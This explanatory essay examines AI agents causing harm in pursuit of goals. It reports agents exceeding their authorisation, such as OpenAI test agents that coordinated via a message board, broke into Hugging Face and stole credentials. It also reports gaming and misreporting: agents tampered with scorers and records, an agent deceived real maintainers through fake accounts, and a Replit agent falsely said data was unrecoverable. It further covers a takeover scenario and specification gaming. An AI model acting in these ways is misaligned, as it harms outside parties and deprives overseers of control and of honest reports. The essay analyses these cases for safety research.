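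Some of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

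On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where it could leave notes for other agents and asked them for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They got into the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied some private data and code.

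Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

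### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the software, so stealing the answers was probably not why they broke into Hugging Face.

The agents did not think this would be enough to pass. Some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a further check on whether an agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate. They tried to replace the target software with easier versions, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this work, hoping to find information there about how the scorer worked.

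METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gain credentials or shared computers | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent or share out the work | 25 |
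| Reset the target software | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main reason was learning about the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident. METR's account of the final attack is more convincing, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution.

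OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

This shows a weakness in the second of the four questions, whether the harmful act helped with the goal. Breaking into Hugging Face did not help, but the agents did it because they expected it to. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent expected the act to help, and by that test the attack was instrumental harm.

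### Why the hardest tasks mattered

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. We would expect this if agents cheat when they have no better option. An agent gains little by attacking another company if it can pass honestly, or by locking out its supervisor if it can send the supervisor a progress report instead.

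The time agents spent working may also have affected whether they used the message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use it. An agent stuck on an impossible task would keep working for longer and so have more chances to find the board. The 93% figure does not separate this effect from the effect of having no honest way to pass.

OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which reinforced the cheating. Such cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams, and it believes this taught some of them to look for teammates even when they were supposed to work alone.

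### Agents that gave up their own chances

Many agents helped the group at the expense of their own tasks. An agent could help the others learn about the scorer by submitting an answer and having a program send back information while the scorer ran. This could spoil the agent's own result, and the agent would no longer be running when the information arrived. Agents looked for volunteers to do this, especially among those with little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard.

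One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. But it had already seen its flag and thought the scorer would fail it for that, so it eventually agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Bostrom allowed for this apparent exception to the claim that agents will generally try to stay in operation. He noted that a program with copies may not need any particular copy to survive. The agents took more care to keep the project going than to keep themselves running. For instance, the agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

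The behaviour also partly fits the rest of Bostrom's argument. Agents with many different tasks all found it useful to understand the scorer, and two-thirds of the 100 in METR's sample wanted credentials or shared computers, often without a clear idea of how these would help. But nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, with similar training and the same test to pass, so this is a poor way to tell whether agents with very different goals would seek the same things. A trained habit of teamwork could explain much of the cooperation.

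### Objections and refusals

The instructions for each task made clear that only the intended flaw counted, and many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were already doing it. METR found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

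Some agents refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." OpenAI reports that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

Other agents helped break into Hugging Face's servers but refused to do certain things. One gained the power to restart or delete computers that the company was using. It declined to use that power on ethical grounds but kept using the stolen credentials. Another considered emailing a Hugging Face user to ask for access to their private dataset. It proposed this to the group, a second agent vetoed it as a way of manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

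Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to drop an objection. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had approved anything.

No agent is known to have alerted a person. METR searched about 1,300 records and found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

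Agents tried to hide what they were doing, but mostly from automated systems. About 7% of the records contain false outputs that agents planted while testing ways to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people, such as an agent that described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did find altered outputs in the records OpenAI gave it, but all were small and obvious tests.

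### Limits of the investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

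The investigators also could not run new experiments on the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Most of the records were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR cannot rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators. These problems make the counts of motives less reliable, but they cast much less doubt on the main events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately.

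The 90% figure also covers only agents that were already using the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (an invented number), the 1,200 that used the board were 6% of the total. We can't count the rest as refusing, since most may never have found the board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and it found that its usual product set-up can make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which might have affected how hard they pushed for a passing score.

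### A step towards takeover, or cheating on a large scale?

In a personal essay, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion. She thinks the Hugging Face incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the typical case of reward hacking known six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file.

In the scenario Cotra describes, agents would begin a takeover by setting up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers. They would then interfere with the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gain control of the company and of later AI systems. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up the hidden operation by about the end of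 February 2027, but she does not predict a takeover by that date.

OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking in "an outlier scenario". It attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Forlini also calls it an extended form of reward hacking.

The evidence on motives favours OpenAI's description. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in METR's account suggests they were trying to control OpenAI. They made little effort to hide from people. They also interfered with one another, and their activity fell sharply after many of their runs stopped at about the same time on 12 July.

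But this is only partly reassuring, because earlier reward hacks did little damage outside the test, whereas this one led hundreds of agents to break into another company. Cotra argues that the agents could easily have put the same effort into deceiving people if people had been the obstacle. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. After the period METR studied, agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers, which is closer to Cotra's first step than the attack on Hugging Face was.

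"More than halfway" is hard to assess because no agreed scale runs from cheating on a test to taking over the world. Cotra's scenario also requires agents to keep a hidden project going for much longer, and to want something that controlling a company would help them get. The incident is good evidence that a modest goal can lead to a large, organised attack, but much weaker evidence about how close a takeover is.

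### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a smaller but more personal case in the same month. It had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

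AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
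| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about 21% of its runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort, so the figure is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

In that effort, the agent searched the internet and found a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the challenge, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. It proposed a change that contained malicious code and needed a maintainer's approval. It then looked up the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and created a second account to endorse its own change.

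When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It planned to have the second account support the denial a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases only people's caution stopped the agent, and only narrowly.

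AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not told it not to. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. In this respect the case is more worrying than the one at Hugging Face, where nearly all the trouble involved tasks that no model had solved.

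### Whether Mythos 5 thought the people were real

AISI could not tell at first how far Mythos 5 understood that the maintainers were real people. This matters because an agent that lies to a character in a game has done nothing wrong.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

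When asked, the model could often correctly say who would be hurt, yet it attacked anyway. This weakens the explanation that it simply took everything for a game. But it may not have been considering the danger to real people when it attacked, since a direct question may prompt reasoning that would not otherwise occur. Either way, a developer could not rely on the model's belief that a situation was simulated, because the model seems to reach that belief too easily.

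The agents had a better excuse in four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests by one of Anthropic's partners. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records that found no other cases as serious. The search was very broad, and most of the records may have given the model no chance to reach a real target, so these figures do not show how often models attack real targets when they have the chance.

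Researchers disagree about what to call such behaviour. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries more about people who deliberately give agents the means to do harm. Willison also found the result unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters.

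Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers chose methods nobody had authorised. The developers have a strong commercial interest in preventing this but still haven't managed to. AISI asked the agent to break into a simulated network. Mitchell is right that the set-up made the attack possible, but the agent itself chose to lie to a real volunteer.

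### Two cases from ordinary use

The agents at OpenAI and AISI were taking hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. In two earlier cases, people were using agents for ordinary programming.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked. According to Lemkin's public posts, it also told him that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false.

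The deletion is best described as an error by an agent that was also breaking a rule. The agent had apparently seen what looked like an empty database and tried to fix it. People have often retold the incident as a story about an agent turning on its user, but deleting the records did nothing to help build the app. The agent's remark about panicking is poor evidence, since a language model asked to explain a disaster tends to write what a person might say.

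The other case involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing graphs. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project required a person to be responsible for such contributions. The agent looked into his past work and published an article that, according to Shambaugh's blog, accused him of prejudice against AI and suggested that he was acting out of insecurity. The agent later posted an apology.

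An anonymous person who claimed to run the agent wrote that they had not told it to attack Shambaugh. But they had given it a personality with strong opinions and a refusal to back down.

Shambaugh saw the article as the agent's attempt to bully him into accepting its code. If he was right, this was instrumental harm, since he was blocking the code and public pressure might have changed his mind. But the agent may just have been playing the combative character its operator had described, or writing the sort of angry post that programmers sometimes publish after a rejection. Researchers could test this by running the same agent many times and varying whether the maintainer could still reverse the decision. If it attacked just as often when the decision was final, the article was probably not a means of getting the code accepted.

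### The four questions

The table puts the four questions to each case, with the second reworded to ask what the agent expected.

| Case | Pursuing a goal? | Did it expect the act to help? | Registered as harmful or forbidden? | Told to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, a passing score | Yes, wrongly | Yes, in many agents | Not by any person, but sometimes by other agents |
| AISI test | Yes, solving the challenge | Yes, apparently wrongly | Unclear | Told to hack a simulated network, not to deceive outsiders |
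| Replit | Yes, building an app | It probably expected to fix a fault | It had an instruction to make no changes | No |
| Shambaugh | Probably, getting its code accepted | Possibly | Unclear | Apparently not, but told not to back down |

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of instrumental harm among the four cases, and the AISI case is a clear attempt at it. But both involved a mistake. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get around a check that did not exist, and Mythos 5 was apparently attacking a project that had nothing to do with its challenge. An agent can therefore harm someone in pursuit of a goal even when it misunderstands its situation.

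The difference between error and instrumental harm affects what is likely to prevent a repeat. After the Replit case, the company announced that it would separate the databases agents practise on from live ones. That should prevent the same accident, because an agent that deletes data by mistake has no reason to look for a way past the barrier. OpenAI had a harder problem. Agents built a message board in May, and OpenAI wiped it on 6 July while repairing the system they were using. By 8 July, agents in new runs had found another way to leave messages and built a new board.

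## Why an agent's goals can be easier to foresee than its methods

When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, someone who knew the agents' goal could have guessed that they would look for another way to leave messages. It would have been much harder to guess which way they would find. People often call AI "unpredictable" without saying whether they mean what it will try to do or how it will do it.

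### Four things that can be hard to predict

Imagine that a traveller tells an agent to book a cheap flight to Lisbon. Someone might fail to predict:

- what the agent wants. It may be after the cheapest flight, or only after the traveller's approval.
- which method it will choose. It might compare airlines, or claim a student discount that the traveller has no right to.
- whether it will act the same way twice. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different bookings.
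- what it will do in a new situation. It may handle thousands of ordinary bookings well and then do something strange during an airline strike.

A system can be predictable in some of these respects and not in others. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, unless we know the weather and how many people will be in the room. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs of the same scene, so we can estimate the rate, but nobody could have been sure what would happen in any single run. The CoinRun agent looked entirely predictable until someone moved the coin.

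### The chess argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. When he submitted a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own.

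Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So unless you are that good at chess, you can't predict all its moves. Its programmers couldn't either, but they knew it would try to win and could be fairly confident it would beat most people.

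Yudkowsky compares foreseeing an agent's goals but not its methods to having a friend drive him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't tell whether his friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He can be confident only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

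A person can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a chess game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is better affects his prediction of how the game will end without changing his guesses about the next move.

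Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but RandomBlue will play much worse. Suppose that 5% of your probability on each turn goes to moves that are in fact blunders. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has about an 87% chance of making at least one, whereas Deep Blue checks for blunders and avoids nearly all of them. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that you have missed something and will lose sooner than you thought, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one.

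Another reader objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, although everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. We can predict this just by knowing how the ball tends to bounce at each point, whereas predicting Kasparov's win also requires knowing that he is trying to win. The two cases differ when something gets in the way. The friend finds another route to the airport if someone closes a road, while the ball just stops if the hole is covered.

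Some experimental evidence supports the link between predicting a strong player and playing well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would rate each possible move. The networks played whichever move they expected Stockfish to rate highest, without searching ahead. Larger networks played better than smaller ones, and the largest reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, however, the largest network scored 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish it learned from.

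The network has a weakness similar to RandomBlue's. When several moves would win, it may rate them equally and switch from one winning plan to another, so it sometimes chooses a good move every turn and still fails to finish off a game it has almost won.

The chess argument doesn't apply to very simple games like noughts and crosses, where people already know the best move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts it to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it and see what it plays.

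The comparison with Deep Blue has a more serious limit for today's agents, because Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code and nobody writes a final goal into a language model. We may therefore not know the agent's goal, which was the most useful thing to know in the chess case. An agent's goal is easier to foresee than its methods only if we have good evidence of what the goal is.

### Seeking resources in unpredictable ways

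In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligent machine will do. This seems to conflict with his conclusion that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources.

The claims are compatible because one is about particular actions and the other is about a broad category of them. Suppose an agent might follow any of 100 equally likely plans, and 90 of them involve getting more computing power. We would have a 1% chance of guessing the plan, but a 90% chance of being right that it involves getting more computing power. Arbital's page on instrumental convergence reduces the question to whether the agent will ever gather more resources. With only two possible answers, even a much less intelligent observer can make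 a good guess.

This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that agents will seek resources. The 90 in the example is invented, and the dispute between Bostrom and critics such as Sharadin and Gallow is largely about the real number. The category also has to be broad. Predicting that an agent will acquire resources is safer than predicting that it will mine them with pickaxes, because a clever agent is likely to know a better way. Tarsney proved that some options can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants.

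Predictions about instrumental goals are also less reliable than predictions about final goals. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will give one up if that leads to checkmate. Someone who thought the program had a drive to protect pawns would mispredict its moves when a sacrifice wins the game. The agent at OpenAI that agreed to end its own run for the sake of the group would have surprised anyone who expected agents always to keep themselves running.

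A broad prediction can still be useful. A company that expects its agents to look for ways to contact one another can monitor everything that passes between them, without guessing which channel they will find.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions by which a system will pursue its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is a general version of the chess argument:

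1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligent machine's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the machine.
4. But a superintelligent machine is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

At most, this proves that nobody can predict all the machine's decisions unaided. Many would still be easy to predict. If someone asked the machine what two plus two is and it had no reason to lie, it would presumably say four. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance and may be able to predict the overall outcome. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simulated physical processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them in full. Some turned out to be predictable on a larger scale, once the small details were ignored.

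Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow from the proof, because we can know that an agent will never do a certain thing without knowing what it will do instead. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over, because it has no means of doing so. Ruling things out is much harder for an agent with internet access, but that difficulty comes from what the agent can do, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't address it.

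### What the halting problem rules out

Another impossibility argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can take any other program, along with its input, and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use it to show that no program can always determine whether another program will harm people:

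1. Suppose there were a program called Harm that could examine any program and its input and always correctly say whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* stops.
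5. So Harm could determine whether *T* stops by examining HaltHarm. This would work for any *T*, which Turing proved impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

In symbols, the contradiction comes from this equivalence:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true ⇔ *T* halts on *I*

The proof is correct, but it has nothing to do with intelligence, since HaltHarm could be a very simple program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no control program could reliably block such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

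Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that the theorem is about a method that works for every program, whereas developers need to know about the program they are building. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behavior is easy to predict. Similarly, no general procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

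CSER also questions the added assumption. Developers could design a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and a machine that can run any program may still choose sensibly which ones to run. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out the steps of any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that restricted programs would be no use for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which are the reason for wanting a superintelligent machine. That may be true, but it is a guess about engineering, not part of the theorem. They also accept that an approximate check could have an arbitrarily small error rate. The errors could all be false alarms, because a checker that can return "don't know" never has to approve a harmful program, as long as developers refuse to run anything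 it can't clear. But it will also reject some harmless programs, perhaps including all the useful ones.

### A restricted case that people solved

An example in the original paper has since shown how much difference a restriction can make. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A "busy beaver" is a machine that does the most before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues first published their argument in 2016, they used busy beavers to show how hard such questions are. Nobody had yet proved whether about 40 of the machines with only five states would ever stop.

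An online collaboration has now settled every five-state case. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops when it starts on a blank tape, and checked the proof by computer. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) describe some of the collaboration's tools in *Turing machines deciders, part I*. Each tool detects one kind of endless behaviour and returns "unknown" for anything else.

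Turing's theorem still holds, but it did not prevent people from answering the question for this restricted class. These machines are tiny compared with any AI model, and even six-state machines are far harder to analyze. One found by 2016 runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps before stopping. So the result is no evidence that anyone could check a large model in the same way.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that are certain to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could try every possible input and check every output. In practice this is infeasible, because even a 100-character message takes up about 800 bits, which allows more than 10<sup>240</sup> different inputs. A filter that replaces any bad output with a safe one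 would take less computation, but someone would have to write a rule that correctly identifies bad outputs.

Turning the model into an agent can also undo the guarantee. Each call to the model stops, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible in theory to check the agent, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the agent safe. A filter that checks one output at a time could also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent.

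In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that no such guarantee would hold for a machine that can rewrite itself. Even if people had verified the current version, no algorithm could determine in every case whether the next version would still be safe. Adding a second machine to supervise the first would not help, because a supervisor capable enough would also need to be supervised.

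CSER's objection seems to apply here too. Even if developers can't predict every possible self-modification, they can allow only the changes they can check. Gumbau Mezquita would say that a machine restricted in this way is no longer fully general. That loss may be acceptable, and the theorem doesn't show how much less useful the machine would be.

None of these results shows how likely an agent is to cause harm. CSER adds that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees, because it is so complicated. That complexity is a much better reason to worry about today's agents than the halting problem is.

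### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

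The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the course. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The researchers knew exactly what they were rewarding, and they could have correctly predicted that the agent would get a high score. But they wrongly assumed that the way to get one was to finish the race. In chess, winning is both what the program aims for and what its programmers want, so a surprising route to victory does no harm. In the boat race, the agent got a high score without doing what the researchers wanted, which they had not realized was possible.

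They could have noticed this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a normal race takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while a lap of the lagoon takes three seconds and earns 30. Two minutes of circling would then earn 1,200 points, which is easy to work out for anyone who thinks of doing it. A method can therefore surprise people just because nobody looked for it, even if it isn't too clever for them to have found.

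In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report collecting about 60 examples of systems that did what the wording of a task required without doing what its designers wanted. In one, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The designers had overlooked that the people judging could see the scene from only one angle.

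*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* mentions another well-known case, in which researchers used a process modelled on evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The designers knew what they wanted but had overlooked that the circuit could use those radio signals.

The same paper shows that such gaps are hard to rule out. If an agent can use any strategy, including random mixtures of strategies, then almost any score that differs from the real aim can go up while the agent does worse at the real aim. If the agent can choose from only a finite set of strategies, some scores avoid this problem. But a given agent may not find a loophole that exists. Krakovna and colleagues warn that better learning methods will find loopholes that weaker ones miss, so a badly chosen score may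 seem to work well until the agent improves.

### When a surprising method is harmful

The same ability lets an agent find both loopholes and good ideas. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished expert players and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place this move, known as Move 37, at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego brick at the other. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Both met the stated goal in unexpected ways, but only Move 37 gave people what they wanted.

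Surprise also depends on how much the observer knows. Nearly every move by a grandmaster would surprise a beginner, and the lagoon might not have surprised a player who knew the game well. Whether an act is harmful doesn't depend on what the observer knows, and some harmful acts are entirely expected.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A thermostat turns on the heating on a cold night | An agent breaks into a hospital's computers because a criminal told it to |
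| Surprising | AlphaGo plays Move 37 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |

A better test is whether the method damages something that the goal leaves out. AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, so its worst move would have lost a game. An agent that works among people has many more ways to succeed, and some of them harm people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that manages traffic to suit its users. It could give them better directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both would make the system look successful, but the second would do so by changing what people want.

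Surprise is still a good reason to investigate, because it shows that the designers didn't fully understand the task. They can then ask whether they would have approved the method if someone had described it beforehand, and who it harms. In CoastRunners it harmed nobody, because the boats and fires were simulated. With real boats, circling the lagoon could have killed people, though the method would have been no more surprising.

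## How far the behaviour of today's AI agents can be predicted

Anyone who had watched the boat circle the lagoon a few times could have predicted that it would circle again. Developers can forecast an AI agent's behaviour in the same way, by running it many times and counting how often it does each thing. This works only if the agent behaves much the same from one run to the next, and much as it did in tests when it is put to real use.

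### Consistent and erratic errors

When a model does something its developers did not want, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong thing, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave models the same task over and over, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

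Bias is the distance between the right result and the model's average result. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and that average. Suppose three agents each have to pay many £100 invoices.

| What the agent pays | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| £90 or £110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
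| £100 or £120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The third agent pays £110 on average, £10 too much, and each payment is £10 away from that average, so both parts equal 10² = 100. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". A bookkeeper could correct the first agent by taking £10 off every payment, but nobody could predict whether the second agent would pay too much or too little.

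Hägele and colleagues tested some of the leading models of summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This might be because harder questions take more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more erratic than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But setting a model to reason for longer made its errors slightly more consistent, in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

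The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but just as erratic or more so on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

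Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at long tasks, the failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

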